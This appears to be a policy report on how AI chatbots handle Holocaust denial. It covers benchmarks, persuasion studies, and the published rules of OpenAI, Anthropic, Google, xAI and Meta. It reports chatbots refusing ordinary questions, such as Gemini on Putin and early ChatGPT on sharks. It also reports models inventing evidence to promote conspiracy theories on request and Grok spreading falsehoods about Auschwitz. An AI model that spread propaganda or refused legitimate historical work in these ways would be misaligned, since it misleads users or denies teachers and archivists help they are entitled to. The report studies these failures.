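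In most failures, the chatbots either played down the event or treated the true and false accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". This distortion is harder to notice than Grok's claims about disinfection rooms because every word may be accurate and the tone is professional.

Among the formats requested, models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and best on fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. A 280-character post leaves little room for detail. The grading partly explains the debate results, because a model that sets out both sides as asked can lose marks for not saying which is right.

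No professional historian helped build the benchmark. The researchers compared the judges' votes with those of five people on only 30 answers, and the majority vote in each group matched about 86% of the time. That is good enough to rank models roughly, but small differences between their scores mean little.

### Propaganda on request

When the same researchers explicitly asked for the false version, the failure rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. These figures measure compliance with the request more than lack of knowledge. Grok-3-mini, the most factual model on neutral prompts, failed 83.9% of the time when the user wanted a distorted account.

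More capable models vary widely in how often they try to promote a conspiracy theory when told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four models to persuade people that a conspiracy theory was true and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead. The participants chose the theories, so these figures are not about Holocaust denial specifically.

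An earlier version of Claude ranked first in the ADL's index, which tried to reproduce how ordinary people use chatbots. When researchers instructed chatbots to mislead, Claude Opus 4.6 complied most often, though only 41% of its factual claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A school would therefore need to look at a different test from a company worried about propaganda campaigns.

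A user who isn't looking for propaganda may also ask a question that assumes a falsehood. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested this by writing queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test did not cover the Holocaust, but the difference matters there too, because a pupil who uses a search engine may read only the summary.

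| Test | Type of request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, March 2025 | Judging a statement | Holocaust statements: 3.8 or 3.9 out of 4 for most models, 3.3 for Llama |
| ADL, January 2026 | Five types combined in one score | 21 to 80 out of 100 |
| Ortu and colleagues, neutral prompts | Writing about an event | 10.6% to 31.6% of answers failed |
| Ortu and colleagues, false version requested | Writing propaganda | 80.7% to 96.9% of answers failed |
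| Costello and colleagues, four newer models | Persuading someone of a conspiracy theory | Models tried in 21% to 97% of conversations |
| Huo, August 2026 | Answering queries based on false stories | Chatbots mostly debunked them |

### Answers in other languages

A model that does well in English may do worse in other languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten leading chatbots on news topics in seven languages for NewsGuard. The chatbots made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, and their failure rates in Russian and Chinese were above 50%. These rates include non-answers as well as false claims, so a chatbot that declined every question would get the same failure rate as one that repeated propaganda every time.

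In March 2026, the ADL's *Lost in Translation* compared 800 Persian and English responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to eight prompts about antisemitism and the war with Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), nearly every English answer acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, while Persian answers were vaguer or absolved the government. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, so Persian speakers had no easy way to check its answers.

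These results are a good reason to test chatbots for Holocaust denial in more than one language. Grok made its false claims about Auschwitz in French, so an English-only test could have missed them. The results don't measure denial, though, and eight prompts are too few to draw general conclusions about Persian.

### Refusals and non-answers

Early chatbots often avoided questions about the Holocaust. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) asked two of them whether statements were true. The chatbots were substantially more likely to give no answer when the statement concerned the Holocaust or Russia's war against Ukraine. They also gave more non-answers in Ukrainian and Russian than in English.

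*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) found that three chatbots answered fewer questions about the war than before, although their English answers had become more accurate. Google's Gemini would not answer questions about Vladimir Putin's responsibility for war crimes in any of the three languages tested. A developer can reduce false answers by making a model answer fewer questions, but users with honest questions may then get no answer.

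In the ADL's March 2025 test, the share of non-answers ranged from 1% for Gemini to 26% for Llama. Llama also gave the most biased answers and Gemini the least biased. Models refused most often in the two categories about Israel and the war in Gaza. The researchers could also record a non-answer when a model replied in its own words instead of choosing a letter, so a model that rejected a false statement about the death toll and gave the correct figure might have counted as refusing. The ADL acknowledged that a refusal could reflect caution or be another form of bias.

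The wording of a refusal also matters, because a teacher who asks for deniers' arguments with rebuttals may reasonably resent a lecture about antisemitism. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's models were better than others at avoiding judgmental refusals.

These tests were not designed to measure over-refusal in Holocaust education. To measure it, researchers would have to mix forbidden requests with similar ones that the developer allows, such as translating a denial pamphlet for an archive. If a model refused 95 of 100 requests for propaganda but also 40 of 100 allowed requests from archivists and teachers, a test with only the propaganda requests would make it look excellent.

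### Invented witnesses and victims

A model can also falsify history without anyone intending it. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, warned that AI could invent testimony and citations about the Holocaust. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial condemned AI-made pictures that purported to show victims of the camp.

Someone who shares a picture of an invented Holocaust victim may want to honour the dead, but deniers can expose each fake and use it to cast doubt on genuine photographs. A classifier trained to detect hatred would probably miss the picture, because neither the image nor a respectful caption attacks anyone.

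Ortu and colleagues asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated the Urals. The prompt did not name the disaster, and one model made up a plausible story about a burst dam that killed hundreds of people. A pupil who asks for "a survivor's account" without naming a survivor could likewise get an invented one.

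Citations help only if the sources are reliable. In the Persian audit, Grok cited a Star Trek fan account and one that appeared to impersonate Iran's supreme leader.

### Conversations that change minds

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories. They had 2,190 Americans chat with the model about a theory they believed. Nieman Lab reports that belief fell by 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. The effect was weaker for people who considered the theory central to their worldview, according to MIT Sloan.

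In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the same method on 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories. One was the false claim that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable. Nazi records and tens of thousands of witnesses document the Holocaust. The ADL, which supported the research, released the results in November 2025.

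Participants described their belief and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another group talked to the model about working from home. The rest only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points, or 16%, compared with the conversation about working from home. It lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare statement did, which implies that the statement alone lowered belief by about four points. The pattern was similar for all six theories, but the Holocaust theory had the fewest believers, so its result is less certain than the overall average.

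About a month later, 896 people answered a second survey. Average belief among those who had discussed their theory was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. But the estimated effect had shrunk by about half, mainly because belief in the comparison group had also fallen.

The conversations worked less well on the most committed believers, and they did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points, but the evidence that this lasted is weaker because one of the two follow-up analyses found no significant effect.

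Unlike a fact sheet, a model in conversation can respond to a person's own reasons. Nearly half of the claims that participants made to support the idea that the Holocaust was exaggerated were each made by only one person, so no fact sheet could anticipate them all. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared the two methods after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In experiments with 472 and 1,042 people, conversation reduced belief in new conspiracy theories more than a fact sheet or an unrelated chat did.

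But models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues had people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory talk to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. People found the model more informative, and its arguments stronger, when it argued for the theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as effective at misleading people.

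Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left its debunking about as effective as before. Some of the remaining effect came from true statements arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Grok did something similar when it mentioned, correctly, that the SS used Zyklon B against typhus.

A correction can undo the effect of false claims if it reaches the person who was misled. In the first experiment, people misled by the model then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The people who saw Grok's reply on X had no such follow-up.

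### Answering a doubter

If a user has read that Auschwitz had no gas chambers and asks a chatbot whether that is true, a refusal leaves the claim unanswered, and the user may take the refusal as a sign that there is something to hide. The experiment on antisemitic theories did not test refusals. The closest thing it tested was a bare statement that a belief is dangerous, which had less than a third of the conversation's effect.

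These results support answering the user with specific evidence, as long as the model gets the facts right. They give no reason to write a denialist article for someone who asks for one. The models were instructed to change people's minds, so a chatbot that simply answers a question might have a smaller effect.

A committed denier may well reject an accurate account of the gas chambers, but it gives them nothing useful for propaganda. Rabb and colleagues thought a central challenge would be getting believers to talk to a debunking chatbot, but a doubter who asks about the gas chambers has already started that conversation.

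## What AI developers' published rules say about denial

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not name Holocaust denial in their main rules on hate and accuracy, so readers have to work out how the models should handle it from general rules about hate speech, facts, persuasion and fiction. Those rules make it clear that a model should tell the truth when a pupil asks whether the gas chambers existed. They are much less clear about what it should do when a user asks for a denialist essay.

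AI developers publish model specifications, which cover what the model should write, and usage policies, which cover what customers may do with the model and its answers. A company can enforce its usage policy by closing an account. For example, the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 calls for OpenAI's models to make up government statistics for a user writing a satirical article (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies.

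The same division applies when a user asks the model for a lesson on deniers' arguments, then cuts out the rebuttals and posts the rest. The model has followed its rules, and OpenAI can act only against the user.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

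The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the "red-line" principles unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. The red lines forbid using OpenAI's models to help commit genocide or persecution, which is different from lying about a past genocide. He considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, so the detailed rules of October 2025 probably survive in substance, though OpenAI may have changed individual clauses.

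His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. A politely worded denialist essay is one such case.

An earlier change is more relevant to denial. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified on 18 August 2026 how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Deniers often put a falsehood inside a question. For example, asking who invented the figure of six million assumes that someone did, although the Nazis and their accomplices murdered nearly six million Jews. A model that answers by naming possible inventors accepts the false premise.

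The 2025 text already contained a rule that the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question, even if the user's opinion is obvious.

### Which rules a user can change

OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers, the businesses that build on the model, can change developer rules, and both developers and users can change user rules. Guidelines have the least authority, because the context of a conversation can be enough to set them aside.

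| Rule in the October 2025 text | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Write no hateful content about protected groups | Root | Nobody |
| Write nothing that praises or helps violent extremist agendas | Root | Nobody |
| Follow local law and disclose what it removes | System | OpenAI |
| Give objective, evidence-based answers | User | Developers and users |
| Argue any side of a question of opinion on request | User | Developers and users |
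| Avoid no topic merely because it is controversial | Guideline | Developers and users, including by implication |

The ban on hateful content covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as religion or race. The model may still refer to such content or depict it "from an objective point of view" for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as it does not endorse or legitimise it.

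OpenAI's related rule on extremism includes an example that shows how much context it expects in an answer. A user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. In the approved answer, the model quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, identifies it as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanises Jews. In the rejected answer, the model quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time.

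So a date and a source are not enough. This is stricter than it looks, because a historian might consider the second answer a normal caption. But it adds little work for the user, because a model can write the commentary itself, whereas YouTube expects a teacher to add commentary to an archive film.

Under OpenAI's rules, the model should rely on evidence and reliable sources for factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, it should usually describe different views without choosing one, but it should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. The model should therefore give the evidence when a user asks whether the Holocaust happened, and clearly say no if asked whether it was justified.

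OpenAI doesn't want the model to lecture. In one of its published examples, a user says the Earth is flat and shows no interest in discussing it. The approved reply notes that scientists disagree and adds that the model is "not here to persuade you". If the user gives a reason, such as the flat horizon, the model should explain why the horizon looks flat and offer evidence that the Earth is curved.

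This approach would work well for a doubter who mentions a specific claim about the gas chambers, but less well for someone who just repeats that the Holocaust is a hoax, because the model would state the facts once and stop. In the experiments on antisemitic conspiracy theories, by contrast, the model had instructions to change people's minds. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because a company that lets its chatbot campaign against false beliefs could also let it campaign for the company's own opinions.

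Under these levels, the rule against hate is fixed, but the rule in favour of facts is only a default that developers and users can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. A user who explicitly asks for false history has likewise overridden the default of accuracy. Only the fixed rules can then stop the model, and they cover hate and violent extremism, not falsehood. Until October 2020, Facebook similarly would not remove denial just because it was untrue.

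### Where a denialist essay falls

Suppose a user asks for a persuasive essay claiming that the Nazis built no gas chambers. The Nazis did build gas chambers, and the SS used them to murder Jews at Auschwitz and other camps. The user doesn't mention Jews or explain what the essay is for.

OpenAI tells its models to refuse only when its rules require it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, described the Spec as covering every reason for which OpenAI intends its models to refuse. If none of those reasons applies to the essay, the model should write it.

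OpenAI's rule on arguing any side seems to support that. One of its examples is a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader, and OpenAI treats a refusal as an error. In the approved answer, the model argues that parts of his rule, such as industrialisation, were effective, and also states that his regime killed millions through forced collectivisation, purges and the gulag.

The Stalin answer works because the argument and the facts are compatible. A writer can praise Soviet factories and still give the death toll, but an essay arguing that the gas chambers did not exist cannot describe them truthfully without refuting itself. The rule also covers points on "an opinion spectrum", but whether the SS gassed people at Auschwitz is a matter of fact. The rule's other examples concern taxes, building heights and OpenAI's own secrecy.

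That makes the rule a poor reason to write the essay, but the reason to refuse has to come from the ban on hateful content. The ban clearly applies if the essay accuses Jews of inventing the genocide, but if it discusses only ventilation and cyanide, a strict reader could object that the ban doesn't apply because no sentence demeans anyone.

The better reading is that the ban still applies, because the essay's conclusion implies that the survivors lied. The context exception would then not cover the essay, since a persuasive essay endorses its own claim. But this reading depends on treating denial as an attack whatever its tone, which OpenAI leaves readers to infer. Facebook put that rule in writing in 2020, and OpenAI could do the same by adding one example to its text.

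Adding a disclaimer would not make the essay acceptable. When a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the terrorist group ISIS, OpenAI rejects an answer that condemns ISIS and then supplies the pamphlet. In the approved answer, the model declines to write it but explains how such pamphlets work, how to recognise someone at risk and how teachers can respond. The equivalent here would be to decline the essay and offer deniers' main arguments with the evidence against them. This follows OpenAI's "safe completion" policy, adopted in September 2025, under which a model gives whatever help it safely can instead of only refusing.

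If the user wanted the essay aimed at German teenagers, another root rule might apply. OpenAI forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, but it allows a general political speech for a broad audience.

The rules are harder to apply to fiction. OpenAI wants its models to help with role-play and creative writing without imposing an objective point of view, and to write untrue things when nobody would expect the truth. So a model may write a character who believes the Earth is flat. OpenAI explicitly makes an exception for erotica and gore in artistic contexts, but its exception for hateful content mentions critical, analytical and educational contexts, not artistic ones.

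A scene in which a survivor's granddaughter confronts a denier would probably count as critical. A long, unanswered monologue by the denier would be hard to distinguish from the essay and easy to copy out of the novel.

### Translating and summarising denial

OpenAI has a separate root-level rule for requests to transform text that the user supplies. The model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, format or correct the grammar of that text, even if the result would contain "restricted" or "sensitive" content, which the model would not normally write.

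OpenAI reasons that transforming text the user already has adds little risk, and that other tools can do much of the same work. It also says such requests have many legitimate uses, including content moderation.

The exception has limits:

- The user must paste or attach the text. The model may not fetch it from a title or a web address.
- The model may not add forbidden material or fill in missing parts.
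- The exception does not override rules outside the two categories.

The last limit raises a problem for denial because OpenAI does not clearly classify hateful text as either restricted or sensitive content. It gives dangerous information and private personal data as examples of restricted content, and erotica and gore as examples of sensitive content. The ban on hate appears after these and has its own exception.

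If hateful text counts as sensitive, an archivist can paste in a denial pamphlet and get a full translation. Otherwise, the archivist has to rely on the exception for educational use, which requires context that keeps the translation from endorsing the pamphlet. The stated reasons favour counting hateful text as sensitive. A moderator who asks whether a post is antisemitic needs the model to read such text, so it would make little sense to mention moderation as a legitimate use and then exclude it.

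Even so, OpenAI's reasons are stronger for classification, which gives a propagandist nothing to publish, than for translation or correction. A translation can bring an old pamphlet to new readers, and correcting a draft makes it better propaganda. The company is right that other software can translate and correct spelling, so a refusal would not stop a determined neo-Nazi, though it would stop many archivists, who are more likely to give up or to look for a human translator they cannot afford.

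OpenAI says it may monitor accounts for unusual activity or block particular requests, because the model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A user's purpose is hard to judge from a single translation but clearer from a request to translate one pamphlet into twenty languages.

OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception for generating new restricted or sensitive content. A researcher could ask the model to sort 500 existing denial posts but not to write 500 more for training a classifier. That rule is hard to reconcile with the propaganda example, in which the model supplies a hateful quotation the user did not provide. It is probably acceptable to generate one short, labelled quotation but not a large set of invented ones, though OpenAI does not state where the limit is.

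The model should also not alter the user's text. In a chat, it may translate the pamphlet and then point out that its claims are false. When a developer asks for "just the translation" so that a program can process it, the model should add no comment. The translation then carries no warning about the false claims, and the developer becomes responsible for adding one.

### Omissions required by local law

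OpenAI tells its models to follow applicable local law. If a law requires a model to leave out something the Model Spec would allow, the model must tell the user in every affected response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything the law required it to add.

In France or Germany, this duty would rarely affect an ordinary answer about the Holocaust, because the model should not deny it anyway. It could matter for a translation, because if French law prevented the model from translating a denial pamphlet, the archivist would at least learn why.

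The duty matters more where a government denies a genocide, as Turkey's does with the Armenian genocide. Suppose a court there ordered OpenAI to remove the word "genocide" from answers about 1915. The model would have to tell Turkish users that it had left something out for legal reasons, and they could then look elsewhere. By contrast, someone in a country where Facebook hides a post may never find out that it exists.

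Without such a law, the model should not avoid the subject. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a pleasant account of the square's architecture and parades. An answer about the Armenians in 1915 that mentioned only wartime hardship would fail for the same reason.

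Telling users that something was left out helps them little if the omission is the main fact. OpenAI also requires the model to preserve users' ability to form informed opinions, which seems to rule out giving only the state's version. The company would have to decide whether it could obey such a court order and still meet that requirement.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes helping to make biological weapons but not denial, and it leaves most other decisions to the model's judgment.

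Anthropic's constitution says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions but avoid false balance. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly even if some people dislike it, so it should give the pupil a plain answer. The constitution also says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and it does not count persuasive writing or role-play requested by a user as lying. As under OpenAI's rules, honesty alone is therefore no reason to refuse to write a denialist essay.

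Claude has to weigh the possible harm against the value of the task. Claude's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Novelists, neo-Nazis and students practising rebuttals might all ask for a denialist essay. A list of deniers' claims with answers would serve most of the students, while a polished essay would be most useful to the neo-Nazis. This reasoning favours declining to write the essay, but a different model, or the same model on another day, could decide differently.

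The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy prohibits Claude's users from promoting hateful behaviour or advancing conspiracy narratives that target a group. The accusation that Jews fabricated the Holocaust is such a narrative. Readers have to infer whether the policy also covers an essay that only disputes the existence of the gas chambers.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also does not mention denial, although YouTube's rules do. The AI policy forbids users from generating hate speech and allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, the same four as in YouTube's exception.

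Google's guidelines for what its Gemini chatbot should produce restrict false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and statements that dehumanise protected groups. A false death toll does not obviously threaten anyone's health or money, so here too the case against writing denial depends on the rule against dehumanisation.

xAI's acceptable use policy is much shorter. It asks people to obey the law, avoid harming others and respect the company's safeguards. The system prompts that xAI began to publish in May 2025 reveal more about the model. In early July, one of them told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". xAI removed the line after Grok praised Hitler.

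The condition should have excluded both that praise and the later falsehoods about Auschwitz, since no evidence supported either. But if a model treats a denier's pseudo-technical claims as evidence, the condition won't stop it from repeating them. A rule that named common false claims would depend less on the model's judgment.

### Meta's internal standards

Meta's rules for its chatbots became public through a leak in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots, and described its standards as limits, not as ideal answers.

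The standards banned hate speech, with an exception that let a chatbot write statements demeaning people because of a protected characteristic. One acceptable example was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which is false and racist. The chatbot could also write false content if it made clear that the content was untrue, such as an article falsely saying that a living member of the British royal family had a disease.

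Reuters did not report any passage on Holocaust denial. If the rule on false content applied, a chatbot could have written a denialist article labeled as false. A reader can easily delete such a label, and OpenAI rejected the same solution for the ISIS pamphlet.

The standards also let the chatbot produce material that Meta barred users from posting on its social networks. A user could have asked the chatbot for the racist paragraph, posted it on Facebook and had it removed as hate speech. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies online speech regulation, told Reuters that producing such material is a different question from allowing a user to post it.

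| Developer and text | Does it name denial? | Context exception | Who may override the rules | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Not in the rules on hate, extremism or accuracy | Critical, analytical or educational use | Nobody for hate; developers and users for accuracy | Allows untrue statements, but the ban on hate has no artistic exception |
| Anthropic, constitution, January 2026 | No | No fixed clause; the model weighs the value of the task | Businesses and users can adjust defaults within Anthropic's limits | Does not count as lying; the model weighs the harm |
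| Google, prohibited use policy, December 2024 | No | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic use | Google can make exceptions | Artistic exception |
| xAI, acceptable use policy, 2025 | No | No specific clause | xAI, which also controls the system prompt | No specific clause |
| Meta, internal standards, 2025 | Not in the passages Reuters reported | Allowed some demeaning statements | Meta | Allowed false content with a label |

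### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI concedes in the new Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, notes. The version from a year earlier contained the same sentence.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the company's Model Spec. OpenAI chooses both the rules and the tests, so outside studies are a useful check.

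*SpecEval* found OpenAI's models relatively good at avoiding judgmental refusals. It took more than 100 statements from developers' specifications, generated prompts to test each one and used the developer's own model to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Using the developer's model as the judge tests whether a company's models interpret its rules consistently. It can also hide errors, because a model that does not recognise a polite denial as hateful may make the same mistake when it grades one.

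In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests in which two principles conflict and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models broke their own specification far more often in the cases where the models' answers differed most.

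A request for a denialist essay creates this kind of conflict, although the study did not focus on denial. One principle favours helping people argue a position, another forbids hate, and the developer has not stated which applies, so a model can comply one day and refuse the next without clearly breaking its rules.

A model that scores high on following the rules may also still produce bad results. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, even though the researchers had told it to. An examiner applying the 2025 rules could count some of those refusals as over-refusal, because users may override the default of accuracy, while someone worried about propaganda would consider them correct. OpenAI would have to decide how its rules should treat persuasive falsehoods before anyone could grade such refusals consistently.

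## Which moderation lessons hold for a model, tested on example requests

Platforms learned about context, intent and wrongful removals by judging posts that other people had written. A model writes the text itself, usually for one reader, and can correct a falsehood in the same reply. A developer should therefore keep the platforms' lesson about wrongful removals but mostly drop their practice of asking people to make their intent clear. The lessons about context and scholarly exemptions partly apply.

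### Host and author

| | Platform | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A user | The model, at a user's request |
| Who reads it | Anyone the platform shows it to | Usually one user, who may then share it |
| Evidence about its purpose | The post, and sometimes the comments and the account | The conversation, and sometimes memories of earlier ones |
| Possible responses | Leave up, label, restrict, geo-block or remove | Answer, correct, do part of the task, offer something else or refuse |
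| What a user can do about a mistake | Appeal | Rephrase the request or try another model |

People write most of the posts on a social network, but software writes a chatbot's answers. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, calls this difference fundamental but still thinks developers can learn from the platforms. American law gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post, but it is less clear whether that immunity extends to systems like ChatGPT. Hendrix (2023), in *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, asked three experts about this, and each had a different view of the problem.

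*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many platforms handle AI-made posts like any other user post and hold the person who shares them responsible. If a user gets a chatbot to write a leaflet denying the Holocaust and posts it on Facebook, Facebook will act against the user. Only the developer's rules, and in some countries the law, can stop the chatbot from writing the leaflet.

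Yang and Crosier Samuel, in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*, describe a Harvard class with Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI. The class placed chatbots between Facebook, where people expect a lot of moderation, and Google Docs, where people can type whatever they like because the document is private. Users expect their chats to be private too, but the company that runs the chatbot shares some responsibility for the text, and users may publish it in ways the company cannot predict. Fisher et al. imagine a case where someone copies a model's advice to eat a small rock every day and it goes viral.

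Grok's replies on X were public from the start. A company that connects its chatbot to a social network knows the replies will be public, so it can reasonably hold back doubtful answers that it would allow in a private chat.

A wrongful refusal usually harms the user less than a wrongful removal. Scott Allsop's pupils lost about 120 history clips when YouTube closed his channel, whereas a teacher can still write a lesson plan or ask another model if the first one refuses. But many products run on the same few models, so one model's wrongful refusals can affect people who have never heard of the company responsible.

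### How far the comparison goes

Members of the Oversight Board have argued that AI companies should learn from social media before a disaster forces them to. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, accept that content moderation differs from AI governance but call many of the principles for restraining private power "eminently portable". They want AI companies to set up independent, securely funded bodies that would rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons.

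Both writers sit on the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation. They point out that Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". Partial adoption can fall well short of what the Board recommended, as when Meta agreed to measure its enforcement against Holocaust denial but promised to share the results only with the Board. Their proposal would still help with denial, because developers have not published reasoned decisions on difficult requests. But it is about who should supervise a company and doesn't cover what its model should write.

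Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a talk published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, he argued that companies can often agree on their values but cannot sort content consistently. When 12 Facebook employees with a year's experience separately decided which images of suspected child abuse to report, they agreed only about 40% of the time.

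Developers have the same problem because they train models on examples that people or other models have sorted into good and bad. Willner recalled that when ChatGPT launched, it would not give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence. A developer who carelessly trains a model to avoid antisemitism could end up with one that will not discuss Auschwitz.

Willner also pointed out that people who make a thousand decisions a day can use perhaps five or six pages of rules, while a large model can read hundreds of pages before each decision. So Meta had a practical reason to keep its ban on denial simple, but a developer can give a model many exceptions and worked examples. Within a week or two of getting GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers had it matching more than 90% of his own decisions. This shows that a model can apply a written rule consistently, but not that Willner's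 decisions were right.

### Context

Facebook's reviewers removed the Goebbels quotation without considering the comments that explained it. A model is less likely to miss such an explanation because it usually comes in the same conversation. If a teacher spends twenty messages planning a lesson on propaganda and then asks for deniers' five most common claims, the earlier messages show that the teacher also needs rebuttals at a level that suits the class.

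In October 2026 OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully" to its Model Spec. Newsroom America reports that the subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

But this evidence comes almost entirely from the user. A moderator knows where a post has appeared and may also see other people's comments, which are harder for the author to fake. A neo-Nazi can pose as a teacher for twenty messages, then use the model's answers to make a leaflet that does not appear in the conversation.

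Context can also make a model's answer worse. A misleading comment may cause a moderator to misjudge an existing post, but a misleading conversation can change what a model writes. This may have happened when Grok repeated falsehoods about Auschwitz beneath a neo-Nazi's post.

The lesson therefore holds in part. A model should use the conversation to choose the length, level and form of its answer, but not to change the facts or justify writing propaganda.

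### Intent

When the Oversight Board ruled on the Squidward meme, Instagram still asked users to "express your intent clearly" if they shared hate speech in order to challenge it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives nearly the opposite instruction in its section on illicit behaviour. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build one.

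OpenAI wrote this instruction for requests that might involve crime, and denial is legal in many countries. The reasoning still applies, because a stated purpose is worth much less in a chat than on a social network. On Instagram, the caption "every claim here is false" stays with the post where readers can see it, so a denier who adds it weakens the propaganda. In a chat, the user gives the explanation only to the model and can copy the leaflet without it.

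Suppose 900 students and teachers and 100 propagandists ask a model for a denialist leaflet, and the model asks each of them what it is for. If everyone says it is for a class, the share of propagandists is still 10%. If a fifth of the propagandists admit their purpose, the model can turn away 20 people, but it has to question 900 honest people to do so, and 80 of the remaining 980, or about 8%, are still propagandists.

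OpenAI uses similar reasoning about political persuasion. If a man describes himself and asks the model to persuade him to change his vote, it should give general arguments, not ones tailored to him. Otherwise, OpenAI notes, "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the person they want to manipulate.

Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had a similar problem in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from the message board 4chan. The site accepted that researchers might want to study the model but found no way to limit access to them. Gahntz reports that Hugging Face blocked the download but left the documentation and discussion online.

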